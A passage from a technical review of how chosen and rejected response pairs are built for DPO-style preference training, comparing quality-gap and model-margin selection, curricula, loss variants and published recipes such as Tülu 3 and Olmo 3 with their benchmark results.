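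Taking the absolute value of the model's margin keeps some wrongly labeled pairs from scoring high. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model put a wrong answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the model's margin was −5.5 because it favored the correct answer. Plain subtraction would give 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, nearly seven times the average for that method. With absolute values the score is 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, below that method's average of about 1.3. But a correctly labeled pair also scores low if the model strongly favors the wrong answer, even though such pairs are the most useful for training it.

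DPO margins are all zero before training, so Huang, Wu and colleagues use the margin from SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model. SimPO's margin is β times the difference in average log-probability per token between the chosen and rejected responses. Before training, this is the same quantity that Diwan and colleagues used, apart from β. They kept pairs where it was large, whereas Huang, Wu and colleagues prefer pairs where it is small, and both groups report gains.

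The source of the responses may explain the conflict. UltraFeedback's original responses come from many models, so a large difference in probability between two responses may mean that one of them came from a weak model. Huang, Wu and colleagues instead used responses from the models they were training. Their evidence is also stronger, because they compared the top 40% of pairs, about 24,000, with a random 40%. Training Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B on the top pairs rather than the random ones raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score by 2.5 points for one model and 6.2 for the other, and the Arena-Hard score by 4.7 and 7.1.

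Another experiment started with 10,000 pairs and added 10,000 more. The extra pairs were either unselected pairs from further UltraFeedback prompts or pairs for prompts that the model had rewritten. The latter were selected by quality gap or by alignment potential. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores.

| Model and loss | UltraFeedback, unselected | Rewritten, largest quality gap | Rewritten, highest alignment potential |
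|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, DPO | 42.67 | 39.97 | 42.82 |
| Llama, SimPO | 35.75 | 41.12 | 43.76 |
| Gemma, DPO | 62.56 | 63.32 | 63.88 |
| Gemma, SimPO | 66.43 | 66.78 | 66.85 |

The last two columns use the same kind of rewritten prompts, so comparing them is fairest. Alignment potential beat the quality gap by almost three points for Llama but by very little for Gemma. With DPO, Llama did about as well on unselected UltraFeedback pairs as on the best selection.

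The quality gap and the model margin contain different information. *Less is More* found only a weak correlation between them. It found a strong correlation between the margins of a 1-billion and a 3-billion-parameter model, so a developer could use a small model to estimate margins with less compute. Neither paper tests whether its selection works because the selected pairs have a wider range of gaps.

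### Training on large gaps first

Pattnaik, Maheshwary and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Alignment using Curriculum Learning & Ranked Preferences*, applied easy-to-hard training to DPO and believed they were the first to do so. Their method, Curri-DPO, ranks four responses to each prompt from R1 (best) to R4 (worst) and trains in three stages. R1 is always the chosen response, and the rejected response is R4 in the first stage, R3 in the second and R2 in the third, so the gap between the two shrinks as training proceeds.

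In Curri-DPO, the model from each stage becomes the reference model for the next. With a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model, the method scored 7.43 on MT-Bench and beat standard DPO by up to 7.5% on other tests. Standard DPO used only one pair per prompt, so this comparison combines the effects of extra pairs, ordering and new reference models. Pattnaik and colleagues also report that presenting the pairs in order worked better than pooling them.

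Updating the reference model could itself explain part of the gain. Suppose that learning to prefer R1 to R4 also gives the model a margin of 2 for R1 over R3. Under the original reference model, the new pair would start with a weight of 0.12. Replacing the reference model resets the margin to zero and the weight to 0.5, about four times as much. The reset would also restore the weight of large-gap pairs, so the renewed learning doesn't have to come from the smaller gaps.

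Ranking responses separately for each prompt also makes the stages uneven. If one prompt's responses score 9, 5, 4 and 3, its final stage has a gap of 4, while a prompt whose responses score 8, 7, 7 and 6 has a gap of only 2 even in the first stage. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) addresses this by ranking all pairs in the dataset on one scale of difficulty, which depends on the model being trained.

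### Small gaps and imitation

Pang and colleagues tested whether pairs with small gaps are useful when trained with a different loss. They measured each gap as the difference between the two responses' UltraFeedback ratings, split the dataset into three groups by gap size, and drew 5,000 random pairs from each. They trained an SFT-only Llama 3 8B on each sample with DPO.

The group with the largest gaps gave the best AlpacaEval 2 scores, with and without length correction, and scores fell as the gaps shrank. Larger gaps also produced faster learning and larger model margins. These results may be compatible with He et al.'s finding that very large gaps did badly. About half of UltraFeedback's gaps are a point or less, so the top group probably includes many of the 2- and 3-point gaps they recommend.

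Next, Pang and colleagues trained on the whole dataset. Sorting the pairs from large gaps to small ones worked better than a random order. Their full method, MixDPO, also changes the loss for the smallest gaps:

loss = −log σ(m) if the gap is at least 0.5

loss = −(1/T) · log π(y⁺ | x) if the gap is below 0.5

Here T is the number of tokens in the chosen response. The model first trains with DPO on the pairs with larger gaps, then imitates the chosen responses from the 7,387 pairs with the smallest gaps. Pang and colleagues chose imitation for these pairs to avoid likelihood displacement.

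| Model and training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, SFT only | 3.73 | 10.19 | 3.9 | 4.82 |
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 9.37 | 16.77 | 20.4 | 5.94 |
| Llama 3 8B, MixDPO | 14.42 | 36.65 | 16.6 | 6.17 |
| Mistral 7B, SFT only | 2.39 | 1.24 | 3.0 | 4.53 |
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 5.14 | 4.72 | 10.0 | 5.14 |
| Mistral 7B, MixDPO | 7.67 | 6.71 | 10.2 | 5.55 |

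MixDPO did much better than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 but worse on Arena-Hard for Llama, so the gains are less consistent than the abstract suggests. Pang and colleagues isolated the last stage by keeping the DPO stage fixed and comparing three ways of handling the pairs with the smallest gaps. Imitating the chosen responses in these pairs gave a higher length-controlled score than discarding the pairs or continuing with DPO.

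More than half of these pairs may have no gap at all. For another test, Pang and colleagues picked 4,000 UltraFeedback pairs whose two responses had identical ratings. All such ties fall below the 0.5 threshold, so they would make up at least 54% of the 7,387 pairs. In a tie, the ratings don't show which response DPO should favor, while imitation needs only a good response to copy. The benefit of imitation may therefore be weak evidence about pairs with small but real gaps.

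Results at higher thresholds support this reading. The length-controlled score fell to 6.48 when the threshold was 1 and 18,653 pairs were used for imitation. It fell to 3.80, almost the same as before preference training, when the threshold was 1.5 and 30,653 pairs were used for imitation. Pairs with gaps between 0.5 and 1.5 may have been more useful for comparison than for imitation. But too much imitation probably contributed to the drop, because SFT on all the chosen responses lowered the score to 0.27.

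MixDPO may not work by reducing likelihood displacement. Pang and colleagues also tried several remedies for displacement on the same data, and all scored below plain DPO's 9.37. DPO-Positive scored 4.53, DPO with an imitation term scored 4.25, and filtering out 10% of pairs by CHES score gave 8.13. If displacement were the main problem, these methods should have helped too.

The method's results also depend on which pairs it treats as hard. When Pang and colleagues swapped the hardest tenth of pairs with the next-hardest tenth, the length-controlled score fell from 14.42 to 8.72. Measuring gaps with a reward model instead of the original ratings gave a score of 7.05. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, however, both ways of measuring gaps worked about equally well, scoring 29.0 and 29.5, compared with 19.5 for DPO.

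Nath and colleagues treat nearly equal responses differently depending on their quality. If both score at least 7 out of 10, the model only imitates the chosen one. If both score below 4, training only lowers the probability of the rejected one. MixDPO would train the model to imitate the chosen response in both cases, even when both responses are bad.

### Weighting pairs by their gap

Changing the loss lets a developer keep every pair but give some more influence. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, introduced offset DPO, which uses an offset Δ:

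loss = −log σ(m − Δ)

Δ = α · f(quality gap)

The function f grows with the quality gap g, and α scales the offset. The main experiments use the natural logarithm for f and set α to 1, so the weight of a pair is g / (g + eᵐ).

| Quality gap | Offset | Weight at margin 0 | Weight at margin 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 0.75 | 0.29 |

A gap of 1 gives the same weight as plain DPO. Pairs with larger gaps start with more weight and keep it for longer, while pairs with smaller gaps lose influence. The scale of the scores matters because the logarithm is negative for any gap below 1. Multiplying every score by ten would change the weights without changing how the responses rank.

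Amini and colleagues found that the offset loss helped most when data were scarce. They trained GPT-Neo 2.7B to write less toxic text and varied β to find the best trade-offs between low toxicity and little drift from the starting model. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, all of the best trade-offs came from the offset loss, which cut toxicity almost in half, while DPO barely reduced it. With 10,000 pairs, 57% did. More data made up for much of the difference, which fits the claim that large gaps speed up learning.

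The evidence from summaries is weaker. GPT-4 compared summaries from the two methods at five sampling temperatures, with 100 prompts at each. The offset loss won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the comparisons, an average of 53.6%. Each of the five percentages has a standard error of about five points.

*β-DPO* (2024) changes β for each batch instead. If M is the average model margin in the batch, the new value is

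β = β₀ · ( 1 + α · (M − M₀) )

β₀ is the default value, α sets the strength of the adjustment, and M₀ is a running average of M over earlier batches. Suppose β₀ is 0.1, α is 0.5 and M₀ is 1. A batch with an average margin of 2 gets a β of 0.15, and one with an average margin of 0.4 gets 0.07. After each batch, M₀ moves part of the way toward the new average. If it moves a tenth of the way, the batch with a margin of 2 raises M₀ from 1 to 1.1.

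According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), pairs with small reward differences benefit from a low β, which allows larger changes to the policy, while pairs with large differences need a high β to prevent overfitting.

The offset loss therefore makes the policy move further on pairs with large quality gaps, whereas dynamic β limits how far it moves on batches with large model margins. The two methods might still work together, because a pair with a large quality gap can have a small margin early in training. A fair test would compare them on the same data while tracking both the quality gap and the margin.

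### Different gaps for different skills

In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026) used separate training phases to teach a model which strategy to choose and how to carry it out. They had a model solve each of 450 math problems with eight strategies, such as working backwards or checking each step. A judge, Qwen 2.5 7B, scored each solution from 0 to 1 for correctness, efficiency and coherence.

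The first phase pairs the best strategy for a problem with each of the seven others, which gives 3,150 pairs with an average gap of 0.35. The second phase uses 2,680 pairs of solutions that follow the same strategy, many of which pair a flawed solution with its repaired version. The model makes up to five attempts to repair a solution that scores below 0.4 and keeps a repair only if it raises the score.

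Mohsin and colleagues' second phase mixes pairs with small and large gaps, though they say it prioritizes small ones. Only 25% of the pairs have a gap below 0.15, 30% have a gap between 0.15 and 0.30, and 45% have a larger one. The average gap is 0.24, about two thirds of the first phase's average.

Across seven models, accuracy at choosing the best strategy rose from 35–46% to 68–78%, and math scores rose by up to 6.6 points on the kinds of problems used in training. The split between phases makes sense, because comparing solutions that use different strategies can't show whether one is better because of its approach or its execution. But the phases differ in both what the pairs compare and the size of the gap, so using large and small gaps in both phases would help separate the two effects.

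### Does diversity itself help?

None of these studies shows that mixing gaps of different sizes causes the improvement. To test this, researchers would have to keep the prompts, the number of pairs, the average gap and the loss the same, and change only how widely the gaps vary. For example, they could compare a dataset in which every gap is two constraints with one in which half the gaps are one constraint and half are three.

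Pang and colleagues' comparison of sorted and random order comes closest to a controlled test, but it shows the effect of order on a dataset that was already mixed. Direct tests of mixing give little support for the idea that diversity itself helps. Kim and colleagues found no clear gain from mixing gap sizes, though their main mixtures had a smaller average gap than the original dataset, which could have hidden a modest benefit from variety. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, mixing rejected responses from two models gave results between those from each model alone.

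## Evidence from published training recipes

Most of the experiments above trained a small model in a single stage. Published recipes show whether preference pairs still help at full scale, after extensive SFT and often before reinforcement learning. They usually can't show which change caused a gain, because developers change the prompts, the response models, the judge and the loss together and release the version that did best. Some recipes also report tests of individual changes, and one of these tests concerns the quality gap.

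This evidence comes almost entirely from open models, because the makers of the leading closed models disclose little about their preference pairs. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Tülu 3* that none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena had publicly available post-training data.

### Tülu 3

Several studies above started from the SFT-only version of Tülu 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The full recipe continues with DPO, using 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model, and ends with reinforcement learning.

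For most pairs, four models from a larger pool each answer the prompt, and GPT-4o rates every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average is the chosen response, and a random lower-rated one is the rejected response. This produces medium gaps in quality, averaging about 1.4 standard deviations if the quality of the four answers follows a normal distribution, compared with 2.1 for pairing the best with the worst.

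Another 19,890 pairs focus on a single constraint. GPT-4o relaxed one constraint in a prompt, and a response to the relaxed prompt served as the rejected response to the original. Adding these pairs clearly raised the IFEval score, while adding about 26,000 judged pairs whose chosen responses had passed a verifier raised it by only one point. The two sets also used different prompts, but the result suggests that a contrast in one named constraint can raise the score more than a general contrast in quality.

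Lambert and colleagues found that the choice of judge mattered little, since five judges led to average scores within 0.7 points of each other. They also paired the same UltraFeedback responses in more ways, which increased the dataset from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs without improving the average score, but adding new prompts did help.

The largest Tülu 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, had an average score of 77.5 after SFT, 79.6 after DPO and 80.7 after reinforcement learning. DPO raised AlpacaEval 2 from 30.4 to 49.8 and IFEval from 82.4 to 85.0, but it lowered MATH from 63.4 to 59.9. Reinforcement learning then raised MATH to 67.3.

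### Olmo 3 pairs a strong model with a weak one

After Geng and colleagues matched the 8B results using pairs from two small models, the Allen Institute adopted their idea in its next recipe. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of model: Think, which writes out long reasoning before answering, and Instruct, which answers directly.

For Think, Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B wrote every rejected one, on 200,000 prompts. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) had used the same two models earlier that year to make its reasoning pairs. The next table shows both models' scores and how their responses affected a development version of Olmo 3 7B.

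| | Average of ten tests | AIME 2025 (competition math) | LiveCodeBench (coding) | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen responses | 83.2 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote the rejected responses | 35.1 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 62.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B after SFT | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| More SFT, on the chosen responses | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

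Imitating the chosen responses lowered every score, even though a much stronger model than the student wrote them. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the student had already learned from better examples during SFT. Preference training on the same responses, paired with rejected ones, produced a gain of 2.6 points. This fits the earlier finding that rejected responses matter most when the student can no longer gain from imitation. But the comparison doesn't show how bad the rejected responses need to be, because they all came from one source.

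The gain also didn't extend to instruction-following, where DPO lowered the IFEval score by 4.5 points. Responses in Kim and colleagues' large-gap pairs differed in how many constraints they met, whereas the responses in these pairs differ in overall ability, so a large gap in reasoning may teach a model little about keeping to word limits.

### A test of contrast within the recipe

The Instruct data cover 259,922 prompts. About half of the pairs again contrast a response from Qwen3 32B with one from Qwen3 0.6B, this time without written-out reasoning. GPT-4.1 judged most of the other pairs.

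Ettinger and colleagues replaced the previous recipe's judge and response models with better ones, but at first the new judged pairs did no better than the old ones. They suspected that nearly all the responses were now good, leaving little contrast between chosen and rejected ones. To widen the gap, they always included responses from weaker models and always used the worst response as the rejected one.

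| Preference data | Average of nine tests | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | BigBench Hard (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 23.8 | 83.2 | 47.7 |
| Pairs from the previous recipe, OLMo 2 | 55.5 | 35.2 | 84.5 | 55.6 |
| New judged pairs | 55.4 | 47.5 | 80.8 | 51.2 |
| Weaker models added | 56.3 | 44.4 | 81.9 | 50.4 |
| Worst response always rejected as well | 57.4 | 47.0 | 82.3 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | 57.6 | 46.1 | 78.6 | 49.5 |
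| Both kinds of pair combined | 60.4 | 49.8 | 83.0 | 66.9 |

Always rejecting the worst response is the cleaner change, because it should leave the chosen responses as they were. It raised all nine scores, though by only 1.1 points on average. The gain conflicts with Xiao and colleagues' finding that the very worst response is a poor choice for the rejected one. But they took the worst of 200 samples, which was probably a much more extreme failure than the worst of a small group.

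The table also supports Pan and colleagues' view of AlpacaEval 2. The score on that benchmark rose from 35.2 to 47.5 with better responses and a better judge, before either change to the gap between chosen and rejected responses. The two changes to the gap together then lowered the score slightly.

Combining the two kinds of pair gave the best average score, which Ettinger and colleagues take as a sign that each kind teaches something different. But BigBench Hard alone accounts for more than two thirds of the 2.8-point gain over the Qwen pairs, so the evidence for a general benefit is weaker than it appears from the average.

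Scores on AlpacaEval and a set of logic puzzles stopped improving after 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, while scores on competition math kept rising. The team therefore tried several dataset sizes and learning rates and kept the model that did best overall, so some of the final gain may come from this selection.

### Risks of labeling responses by their source

Labeling the larger model's response as chosen takes little effort, but the smaller model is sometimes right when the larger one is wrong. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* checked pairs from models of the same family against known answers and found that exactly one answer was correct in only 18% to 24% of pairs. On reasoning questions, the larger model's accuracy was 6 to 8 points higher, which implies that the label was wrong in roughly a third of the pairs with exactly one correct answer.

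The gap in ability between Olmo's two Qwen models is much wider. If their average scores were accuracies and their mistakes were independent, only the larger model would be right in 54% of pairs, and only the smaller model in 6%. A very large gap therefore makes a crude label fairly reliable.

It also makes the source easy to recognize. Wang and colleagues found that source-based labels made models much more likely to comply with harmful requests. In Olmo 3, the average safety score rose slightly after DPO for three of the four models and fell by 3.2 points for the fourth. One difference is that the rejected responses in Wang and colleagues' least safe datasets came from the student, while Olmo's came from Qwen.

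The recipe may not transfer to smaller students. Curci and colleagues also tested single generator pairs on several small models, and the average gains were below one point, including when Qwen3 32B generated the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones.

Training on pairs judged by another model can also have side effects. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) asked models to pick a brand in 26 product categories. DPO on the Tülu 3 data, which GPT-4o had judged, moved the models' picks toward GPT-4o's by 8 points (90% interval 2 to 14). The preference data contained almost no explicit brand recommendations, so the models seem to have picked up some of GPT-4o's taste from unrelated comparisons.

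### Recipes from 2026

Developers haven't settled on how much chosen and rejected responses should differ. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reuses the Olmo 3 Instruct pairs unchanged for a model with a different architecture, but other recipes use much closer pairs.

*Thomson* (2026) uses DPO to restore skills a model lost during earlier training. Several open models answer each prompt, and a judge compares the answers in pairs, using subject-specific criteria and the original answer as a reference. The answer with the most wins becomes the chosen response, and the runner-up usually becomes the rejected one. If the model in training ranked third or lower, its answer can be used as the rejected response instead, which keeps some of the data on-policy. None of the models that answer the prompts come from the judge's family, because judges can favor answers from related models.

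If the quality of five answers is normally distributed, the average gap between the best and second-best is less than a third of the average gap between the best and worst. *Thomson* therefore uses a much smaller gap than Olmo 3 does, and depends more on the judge to rank close answers correctly. Restoring old skills may need different pairs from teaching new ones, so *Thomson*'s success wouldn't show that small gaps are better.

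In *Ministral 3* (2026), the current version of the policy writes two responses to each prompt, and a reward model decides which is better. The recipe does not control the gap between them, which is usually modest because both come from the same model. Sampling at temperature 0.7, which favors likely tokens, probably narrows it further. The paper reports that this method matched human preferences significantly better than SFT or DPO on fixed pairs, and that it helped to stop responses that never end. Fresh pairs can correct a fault like this as soon as it appears, so the advantage may come more from the timing of the pairs than from the contrast within them.

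*MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026) excludes some of the easiest contrasts when training research agents, which search for information over many steps. A chosen attempt must have coherent reasoning, an explicit plan and a correct final answer. A rejected attempt must still reach a valid final answer, so the model can't learn to tell the two apart merely by whether one broke off. This requirement removes the kind of trivially bad response that may have hurt Xiao and colleagues' widest pairs.

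### Preference pairs and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has taken over much of the training on tasks that code can check. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) describes post-training as two largely separate tracks, with reinforcement learning for math and code and preference optimization for open-ended answers.

*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) follows only the first track. Its models go from SFT to reinforcement learning, because a program can check the answer to every training prompt and the developers wanted to avoid the noise of a reward model. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) uses DPO for writing, instruction-following and safety. It reports that preference learning helps most where people can tell good answers from bad ones but can't list everything that makes an answer good.

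The older two-step method is also still used for open-ended tasks, as in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026). In this method, the contrast in the pairs shapes the reward model and affects the policy only indirectly.

Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 both apply DPO between SFT and reinforcement learning. To test whether DPO still makes a difference when reinforcement learning follows, Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3's 7B Think model with 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, with and without DPO first.

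| Training | Average of ten tests | AIME 2025 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 77.9 |
| SFT, DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.9 |
| SFT, reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 62.4 | 82.8 |
| SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 64.2 | 82.3 |

DPO gave the model a lead of 2.6 points before reinforcement learning, and 2.2 points remained afterward. These are single runs, so the exact size of the lead is uncertain. The preference stage made no useful difference for checkable instructions, because reinforcement learning raised IFEval to about the same level with or without it.

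The lead may last because DPO widened the range of problems the model could solve, and reinforcement learning can only reinforce a correct solution if the model sometimes finds one. With up to 32 attempts per problem, the DPO model solved more competition math problems than the SFT model did.

Longer reinforcement learning can erase gains from DPO. For the 32B Think model, DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 69.1 to 78.6. Reinforcement learning then lowered it to 74.2 after 750 steps and back to 69.1 after 2,300. Between steps 750 and 2,300, the IFBench score rose from 47.6 to 68.1.

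How developers build the pairs can also affect later reinforcement learning. In a fifth of the Qwen pairs for Instruct, the chosen response was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. For chat prompts, Ettinger and colleagues kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens. The resulting model gave shorter answers and scored lower on math after DPO, but it improved more steadily during reinforcement learning and ended up performing better. They suspect that concise answers made better use of the 8,000-token response limit in that stage.

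These experiments vary whether training includes a preference stage and how much the chosen and rejected responses differ in length, but not the quality gap. Researchers could test the gap directly by training one model on each of the two sets of judged pairs, with and without the rule of rejecting the worst response, and then putting both models through the same reinforcement learning. The final scores would show whether the advantage of the wider gap lasts.
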